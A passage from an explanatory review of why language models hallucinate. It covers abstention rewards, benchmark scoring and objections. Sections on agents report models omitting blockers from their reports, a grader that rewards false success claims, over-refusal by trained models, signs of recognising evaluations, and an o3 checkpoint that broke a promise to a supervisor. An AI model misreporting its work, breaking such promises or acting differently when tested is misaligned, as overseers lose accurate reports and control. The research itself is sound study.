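| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
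| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The example searches prevented the collapse even with fixed rewards. Training with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 led to about as many errors as training with a fixed reward of 0.2, but four percentage points more correct answers. Compared with no reward for refusing, AWA-RL avoided nearly seven errors for each correct answer lost, while the fixed reward avoided two and a half. AWA-RL requires running the agent on every training question beforehand to estimate p.

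### Refusing questions that have answers

Most of these studies estimate excessive caution from the drop in correct answers. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, could measure it directly because they labelled each question as answerable or not. A typical unanswerable question asks for x² + y with no information about y. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to say "I don't know" to such questions and explain what was missing.

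Before training, the model abstained on 18.8% of answerable questions and 9.4% of unanswerable ones. Training with a reward that did not penalise abstaining on answerable questions raised these rates to 36.2% and 82.4%. With a one-point penalty for needless abstention, the rates were 20.4% and 68.1%, and accuracy on answerable questions was 57.2%, compared with 46.1% without the penalty. Most of the abstentions that training added were therefore on unanswerable questions.

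Without the unanswerable questions in its training data, the model reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable questions but declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. Too many unanswerable questions can make a model abstain too often. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about events at particular times. When 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, the model largely ignored the option to abstain, and when half had no answer, it abstained on everything. Their reward gave 1 point for a correct abstention, so always abstaining earned an average of 0.12 points per question in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

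The model's learned habit of abstaining did not carry over to other subjects. Before reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions on SQuAD, a reading test, along with 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it declined 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. Training had removed a crude but partly useful caution on a task that was not part of the training.

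### A correct optimum and how training reaches it

A three-way reward with the right values is highest for a model that answers when its confidence is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. But training can only reinforce responses that the model actually produces. If the model never abstains or always abstains, training can get stuck there because it has no examples of the other behavior to reinforce, although neither extreme earns the most reward.

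Jha and colleagues ran into the first problem when they trained Granite on open-ended mathematics. The model originally said "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems. Training with r = −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. It did abstain when they first trained it on examples in which a randomly chosen 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After that preparation and training with r = −0.5, it answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

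Several methods try to keep training away from both extremes by changing the advantages. *UCPO* separates the advantage of an abstention from the group's average performance, and *TIAR* (2026) adjusts advantages to the difficulty of each question. It is simpler to leave abstention out of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with a binary reward, then used software to withhold answers below a confidence threshold. They estimated confidence with a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

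When this method and TruthRL answered the same share of questions, this method's answers were wrong 1.5 percentage points less often on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The method's error rate was 9.4 percentage points lower than UCPO's on average.

In the same comparison, the original model would have been wrong on 84% of the questions where TruthRL abstained, so about one abstention in six replaced a correct answer. TruthRL chose when to abstain only as accurately as software that withheld the original model's answers when several samples disagreed in meaning. Its remaining advantage over that software came from giving better answers, and training with a binary reward also improves answers.

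A system trained with a binary reward can therefore abstain well, provided something outside the model decides when to withhold an answer. But binary training weakened some of the signals that such a system needs. Llama's own probabilities and the agreement between its samples often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The classifier stayed fairly reliable, but only because the researchers refitted it to the trained model, using answers they had already marked right or wrong.

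## What released models and agents show

In a training experiment, researchers can change only the reward. Released models differ in size, training data and several kinds of reward at once, so their error rates show how often they guess but not why.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In the SimpleQA comparison from Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini ranks slightly above the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but it abstained on only 1% of the questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%.

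For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini and got two more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the models would tie when each wrong answer loses about 0.04 points. That penalty suits a reader who wants any answer with at least a 4% chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

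OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how the two models' training differed. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain why one abstains so much more than the other. OpenAI may have changed the reward for the newer model or added training examples of when to abstain, and the percentages fit either explanation.

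### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report, from March 2023, compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability the model gave each option on multiple-choice questions from MMLU against how often that option was right. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training.

These plots are weak evidence about binary correctness rewards. OpenAI's post-training combined imitation of example answers with reinforcement learning from human preferences, and the plots show the model only before and after all of it. People may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong, whereas a correctness check rewards only right answers. The plots also measure the probabilities of the answer letters, so they don't show whether the model would have written an honest confidence beside its answer.

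### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

SimpleQA has become too easy for leading models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with search got 95.1% right, although about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, is harder and allows no search.

Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is graded as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If the model responds that it would need to check a source, the question is graded as not attempted.

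The prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with partially correct answers and abstentions scoring zero. This is the penalty scheme with L = 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

Jackson and colleagues also define a hallucination rate,

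hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. It leaves out correct answers, so it is not the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and abstains on 10. About 24% of its 90 answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. On SimpleQA, the same formula would give o4-mini a rate of 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33%.

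The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer, which is the behavior the argument about guessing concerns. But the rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example correctly answered one of the ten questions it skipped, it would have 69 right answers, 22 wrong answers and nine abstentions, and its hallucination rate would rise to 71%.

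This affects the company's Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.11 for hallucination. The index therefore has a flaw of its own, since it can fall when a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer, although replacing a wrong answer with a correct one always raises it.

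### Error rates in late 2026

When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that scored zero by abstaining on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

Scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark to version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones, and revising those that were ambiguous or faulty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on the new version, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference in scores. The table combines figures from that page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of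 wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other published figures, so they may be slightly off because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 18% | 50% | 48 |
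| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knows the most answers of the four and Gemini 4 Argon the fewest, yet they have the same score. Which model is best depends on the penalty. Carbon leads with a penalty of 1, but Argon would overtake it once a wrong answer lost more than about four points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. (This assumes that the models would give the same answers under the higher penalty.)

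Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% that Artificial Analysis published. Voss probably confused Carbon with Argon, whose rate is 4%. The 4.2% figure is also close to the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, about 4.6%, so a reader could easily mistake it for a correct measurement of that share.

OpenAI's newest models guess more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. So when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, even when told to abstain if unsure. The higher rate does not prove that it gives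 more wrong answers in total, because GPT-6.2 Astra is also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, and higher accuracy leaves fewer questions to get wrong.

A model can be more accurate than its predecessor and also hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that, on the earlier version of the test, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8 percentage points more questions correctly than GPT-6 Sol and had a hallucination rate of 54%, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Sol. Less capable models can also have low hallucination rates. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Kalai and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

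Google's models gave up some accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's accuracy at 50% on the earlier version of the benchmark, 5 points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Argon's hallucination rate was 15%, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and their scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43. A developer that cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to prefer Argon's behaviour.

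The Intelligence Index now gives developers such a reason. Under the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) announced for version 5, Argon scores about 9.6 of the 15 points for this test, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 8.4. Accuracy has twice the weight of hallucination rate, but hallucination rates differ so much more between models that they determine the ranking. It is unknown whether the index influenced Google.

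These rates also depend heavily on the questions. Argon's fell from 15% in September to 4% a month later, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The revision of faulty questions may explain part of the fall, since a cautious model makes few real errors and a handful of bad questions can make up most of its recorded errors. Rates from the two versions of the questions therefore can't be safely compared.

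### Reasoning models and low error rates

Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not always lead to guessing. Developers usually train reasoning models this way, and the results are mixed on whether these models guess the most. Argon's low hallucination rate was measured at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a reference model of a small artificial world. On its twelve hardest settings, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate among the leading models, 15.5%, followed by o3-mini at 17.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17.8% with reasoning switched on and 19.5% without it. Yet OpenAI's o4-mini, from the same generation as o3, was wrong on 75% of SimpleQA. Models of this kind can evidently do well on one sort of task and guess constantly on another, so a single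 hallucination rate is weak evidence of how training affected a model.

Fan and colleagues tested longer conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and used a second model to generate two follow-up questions for each. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system looked up the sources, in full text where possible, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. One response correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions must have answers that do not change.

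| Model | Average hallucination rate without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Reasoning helped the two GPT models and made no real difference to DeepSeek's, but more reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

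These comparisons don't measure the effect of outcome training. For the GPT models, the researchers switched reasoning on or off at test time, so the difference measures the effect of extra reasoning on a model that OpenAI had already trained.

Web search reduced the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On research questions, search mostly fixed the invented references. With search, only 7.0% of Claude's claims cited a source wrongly, but 29.5% still described the source's content wrongly. These content errors may have less to do with rewards for guessing than with difficulty reading the sources, because the models often could not open the PDF files that held the details.

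These rates are much higher than the rate of false statements would be, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. In a check on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

A second experiment by Fan and colleagues is more relevant to guessing. They asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, using the same wording for invented works as for real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented works and struggled more with the obscure ones.

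Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure items because a guess has some chance of being right. This fits Observation 1, under which guessing gains nothing if a question certainly has no answer. But a model could behave the same way without that incentive if a few mentions of a real title in its training data made it overconfident. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because the researchers did not vary how any model was rewarded.

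In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less, so the effect seems to depend on the model. Fan and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that reasoning reduced abstention.

### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as reading files, editing code and running programs. Developers can grade many of these tasks as pass or fail. On SWE-bench, for example, the agent's code patch must pass a set of tests. The agent usually also writes a message telling the user what it did, but the tests don't check that message.

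Suppose an agent has written a patch with a 20% chance of passing. If it submits the patch, its expected reward is 0.2, whether it announces that the bug is fixed or admits that it could not reproduce the bug. If it submits nothing and explains why, it gets 0.

The reward therefore favours submitting a doubtful patch over giving up, just as it favours a guess over "I don't know". The agent's report on its work does not affect the reward, and neither does the confidence that a model writes beside an answer. Training on this reward therefore gives the agent no incentive either to lie about failure or to be honest about it.

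A grader that reads the agent's message can create an incentive to lie. Suppose a missing file makes a task impossible, and a hurried grader accepts false claims of success 20% of the time but never gives credit for admitting failure. A false claim then scores 0.2 on average, and an admission scores 0. Deducting more than a quarter of a point for each false claim the grader catches would make admitting failure the better choice. This follows from the same formula that sets the penalty for a 20% confidence threshold. Rewarding admissions of failure would also work in principle, but it could teach agents to give up early, as happened with the search agents that earned a small reward for refusing.

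Agents can also have evidence of their failures that chatbots lack. A chatbot that gives the wrong birthday may have no way to tell that it is wrong, but an agent that tries to open a missing file receives an error message. If the agent doesn't report the error, it is leaving out information it had.

OpenAI tests for this behaviour separately from factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers "Coding Deception" and a "Broken Search Tool" under the heading of deceptive interactions with users. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

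OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests, both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. However, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could evidently report the obstacles when told to, which supports the view that they had the information but did not use it.

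The finding does not show that pass-or-fail rewards caused the omissions. OpenAI compared finished models, which may differ in many parts of their training, and the link to rewards is an inference from the arithmetic above. Brevity could instead explain the omissions. OpenAI advertises that both new models use fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to write shorter reports may leave out bad news along with other details.

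A result from Artificial Analysis is consistent with this. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about code because it omitted key facts from its answers more often. Those omissions lowered its score, so an incentive to score well on that test can't explain them. But omitting a fact about someone's code differs from concealing a failure, and nobody has shown that the two have a common cause.

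The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz comes closest to blaming the grading. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, not from measurement. It also concerns graders that judge the quality of a response, which an agent can influence in ways that it cannot influence a fixed set of tests.

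Agents may also hide failures more or less often in ordinary use than in tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a change in its results could reflect that recognition as well as a change in its honesty.

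## Objections to the scoring explanation of hallucination

Few people dispute that guessing scores better than abstaining under binary grading. Critics question whether this incentive explains much of the hallucination in language models, and whether changing the scoring would fix it.

### A reward need not become a goal

Observation 1 is about a test-taker trying to maximize points, and a language model may not be trying to do that. Alex Turner made the general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a rewarded response and can do so without giving the model any concept of reward. Knowing which policy would get the most reward therefore doesn't tell us what a trained model will do.

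A model can still learn to guess without pursuing a score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. He gives the well-known example of a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles because this earned points. The boat was reward-hacking, but it could not have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that names random birthdays may likewise be reward-hacking without reward-seeking.

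*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such habits spread. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where a trait becomes more common if organisms with it leave more offspring. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of offspring. In the paper's simplest experiment, the policy was a small table of action probabilities, and the reward depended only on each action's quality. The actions also had a second trait correlated with quality that did not affect the reward. Training made this trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait to begin with, nothing changed.

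Binary grading rewards some attempts to answer and never rewards abstentions, so training makes attempts more common, whether or not the model has learned how the grader works. Training could also make a confident tone more common if the model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, even though the grader ignores tone.

The objection doesn't justify binary rewards, which eliminated abstention in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a model's behaviour can't be predicted only from the policy that earns the most reward. For example, when Granite started out almost never abstaining, it never learned to abstain on mathematics problems, although abstaining would have earned it more reward on some of them.

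In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the separate question of whether large models also become reward-seekers. They did this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to beliefs about reward.

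They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, they looked at harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model followed the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

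A further test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

Theory offers a possible reason for the trend. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model being trained rarely reasons about reward at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because following the grader's preferences scores well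 in many environments. Guessing when unsure is probably a similar strategy, since it raises the expected score wherever grading is binary.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who posts as vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its training was very different from o3's, so both results could be right.

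None of this research measured guessing on factual questions. The closest evidence comes from prompts that state a penalty, where most models changed their behaviour far less than a reward-seeker should. But prompts provide limited evidence, according to Højmark and colleagues, who used fine-tuning instead because a model may disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model to believe that graders reward "I don't know", and then ask it for people's birthdays.

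Reward-seeking would also complicate the proposed remedy. The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time, but its apparent honesty depended on which behavior it predicted the grader would reward. A model trained with a three-way reward might likewise abstain only when it predicts that kind of grading.

### Models may not know what they do not know

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the 2025 preprint in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepts that grading encourages guessing but doubts that new grading can meaningfully reduce hallucination. Even a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" must first detect that it lacks the answer, and it may fail to do so when a question differs from its training data.

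The review's example is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is supposed to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate on this kid, he is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother dies and the surgeon is the father, models gave answers such as "the boy's other mother". The altered question looked like one the models had seen many times, so a penalty for errors would have given them little reason to abstain.

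Evidence from inside language models is more mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name activates features that switch this circuit off, and the model answers. The circuit stays on for an invented name, Michael Batkin, and the model declines. When the researchers interfered with the circuit, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

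The model therefore had some internal sign that it didn't know an answer, and training had linked that sign to abstention. But the sign mostly reflected whether the name was familiar, not whether the model knew the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the abstention circuit. Yax and colleagues found that a model's confidence often tracks how settled its answer is rather than whether the answer is right, which points to a similar weakness.

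Kalai and colleagues' consistency check roughly shows how much of its own ignorance a model can detect. The check used only the model's own answers and judgement, yet it removed about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those models could have avoided many of their errors with information they already had, and better incentives could lead them to use it.

The other third of the errors got through the check because the model gave two wrong answers that it judged to be consistent. After the check, about 13% of Gemini's remaining answers and 25% of GPT-5's were wrong, which is too many for a reader who needs to be 90% sure. A penalty can make a model more cautious overall, but it doesn't identify which of its consistent answers are wrong. The scoring explanation therefore still holds for the first group of errors, but new scoring can reduce the second group only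 to a limited extent.

### Confident errors from limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) attributes hallucination to a shortage of memory. Guo and Li prove that, in an idealised setting, a model with limited memory does best by being confident in some falsehoods, even if its training data are perfect and its score rewards honest confidence.

One objection concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as ID numbers. The model receives a statement and outputs its confidence that the statement belongs to a fixed set of known facts. Everything outside this set counts as false, so the task never requires guessing about facts missing from the training data. The known facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements.

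A doorkeeper who can't memorise a long guest list might use a rule that turns any name into a two-digit code, and memorise only the guests' codes. He would let in every guest and turn away most strangers, but about one stranger in 100 would have the same code as the guest she claims to be, and he would be as sure of her as of a real guest. Bloom filters, which programs use to check quickly whether an item is in a large set, save memory on a similar principle.

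Guo and Li's main theorem gives the price of avoiding such mistakes. Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence in facts, and μ_N the distribution of its confidence in falsehoods. When facts are rare among plausible statements, storing n of them takes at least about

n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in base 2, and the two distributions are the pair with the smallest divergence that keeps errors within the chosen limits. The more sharply a model separates facts from falsehoods, the more memory it needs.

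A model scored by logarithmic loss does best when it gives every fact the same high confidence, x*. It should give most falsehoods a confidence of 0 and the remaining share, q*, the same confidence as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q*) bits of memory per fact. With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of all falsehoods get the same confidence as facts, and with 10 bits, about one in a thousand do.

Logarithmic loss is strictly proper, so an incentive to guess can't explain the errors that a model with limited memory makes when trained on it. Suppose the model trains on equal numbers of facts and falsehoods and has 2 bits of memory per fact. For every 100 facts it recognises, it also wrongly recognises 25 falsehoods, and its loss is lowest if it gives all 125 statements a confidence of 80%. That confidence is perfectly calibrated for this mixture, but it would be far too high if most of the statements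 people asked about were false.

A confidence threshold can't remove only the errors either, because the model can't distinguish the 25 falsehoods from the 100 facts. Its confidence in each of the 125 statements should be 80%. It should therefore accept them all if the penalty for an error is 3, which sets the threshold at 75%, and reject them all if the penalty is 9, which sets it at 90%.

Caution helps much more if training takes it into account from the start. Guo and Li also give the minimum memory for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and may reject some true facts. With 10 bits per fact, a model that rejects no facts accepts about one falsehood in a thousand. Their formula implies that a model allowed to reject half the facts could accept as few as one falsehood in four million, because it can use about twice as much memory for each fact it keeps. But in a very large universe of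 statements, no finite amount of memory brings the share of falsehoods accepted to zero unless the model rejects everything.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some strings outside the set received the same high confidence as those in it. When they put more weight on recognising the true strings, hallucination rose sharply. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 numbers of 13 digits, either random or taken from real books' ISBNs. In all 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the tradeoff between information used and error rates.

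The theorem challenges the scoring explanation in one respect, because it shows that better scoring cannot eliminate every confident error about unpatterned facts. Otherwise the two are compatible. Memory limits which combinations of rejected facts and accepted falsehoods a model can achieve, and scoring influences which combination results. Binary grading favours accepting everything, because rejecting a fact loses a point while accepting a falsehood loses nothing. Guo and Li's advice to put more weight on rejecting falsehoods during training is a change in scoring. Liang and colleagues cite both accounts to explain overconfident errors.

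In Kalai and colleagues' theory of pretraining, a calibrated model errs because it has to spread probability over facts it has never seen, whereas the model in Guo and Li's theorem errs even though it has seen every fact. Real models probably make both kinds of error, in unknown proportions. Those proportions can't be worked out from the number of parameters, because the small transformers stored about 2 bits of these facts per parameter, while the fine-tuned Qwen stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. Search reduces hallucination partly because looking facts up removes the memory limit.

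### Users and raters who want answers

Benchmarks are only one source of pressure on developers, who also train chatbots on human preferences and sell them to people who want answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data used in this training and found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

Preference training may explain the confident tone of hallucinations better than binary grading does. A correctness check gives "3 July" and "I'm not sure, but 3 July" the same score, whereas a rater may well prefer the first. Preference training can also discourage hallucination, since a rater who looks up the date and finds it wrong can mark the answer down. Kalai and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the effective ways to reduce hallucination.

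Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the commercial version of the objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an article for The Conversation responding to the 2025 preprint. He argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would quickly leave for something else. He called 30% a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis, but that analysis concerns rare facts in training text and is weak evidence of what people usually ask. His evidence about users comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain readings.

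The Algorithmic Bridge similarly argues that companies in a competitive market may avoid a new scoring method because it takes effort to adopt and draws attention to flaws in their products. But the same review also calls a chatbot that doesn't make things up the top prize in the most promising market of the era. Commercial pressure could therefore discourage or encourage adoption.

Companies' releases count somewhat against Xing's prediction. Before he made it, OpenAI had already released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions. Google later released Gemini 4 Argon although it answered fewer questions correctly than its predecessor. SimpleQA questions are deliberately obscure, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than 52%. But these releases don't show how users reacted. A company could test this by giving some users a more cautious version of a chatbot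 and comparing how many return to each version. Neither Xing nor The Algorithmic Bridge cites such a test.

Even if users do want more answers, that is a reason to keep the penalty for errors low, not to omit it. Someone who accepts any answer with at least a 30% chance of being right has a threshold of 0.3, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43 points. A chatbot could also offer such a person a guess labeled as a guess, an option that most of the proposed scoring schemes leave out.

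The objection weakens the claim that benchmarks are the main reason hallucination persists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. This happened even though most leaderboards used binary grading throughout, so developers must have had other reasons to reduce errors. They may also have other reasons to tolerate them. No published experiment has separated the effect of benchmark scores from those of preference training and commercial demand.

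### Accuracy as a measure of knowledge

Counting only right answers is a reasonable way to measure how much a model knows. Budescu and Bar-Hillel defended this kind of scoring for human exams because penalties for wrong answers make scores depend on willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Artificial Analysis similarly treats accuracy and the non-hallucination rate as separate components of its Intelligence Index.

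A single score with penalties hides information. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same score on AA-Omniscience, although Claude answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

But ordinary accuracy also depends on a model's willingness to answer, because a model gets no credit for an answer it knows but withholds. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 when the questions came without a scoring rule. The gap shrank to four points when the instructions told both models always to answer, so most of it was due to Claude's greater caution. To measure knowledge alone, a benchmark should at least tell every model to guess when unsure.

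With open rubrics, a benchmark can ask its questions once with an instruction to guess and again with a stated penalty, and publish both scores. The first score measures what the model can answer when it tries, and the second measures how well it decides when to answer. This gives defenders of accuracy the separate measure they want. The two sides still disagree about which score should determine the ranking. Kalai and colleagues have the better argument here, since a separate honesty score has little effect if developers and customers look only at accuracy.

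They want the penalty stated because a score should approximate how useful a response is, and usefulness depends on the setting. They consider a hidden penalty of 1 for each error arguably better than no penalty, but still not right for every question. Stating the penalty in the question makes it an objective matter which response is best.

Outside a test, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and also that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. They suggest that a closed test with a suitable hidden penalty for each question could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be, although it is difficult to decide how harmful each error would be. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess when someone asks about the safe dose of a medicine without mentioning a threshold.
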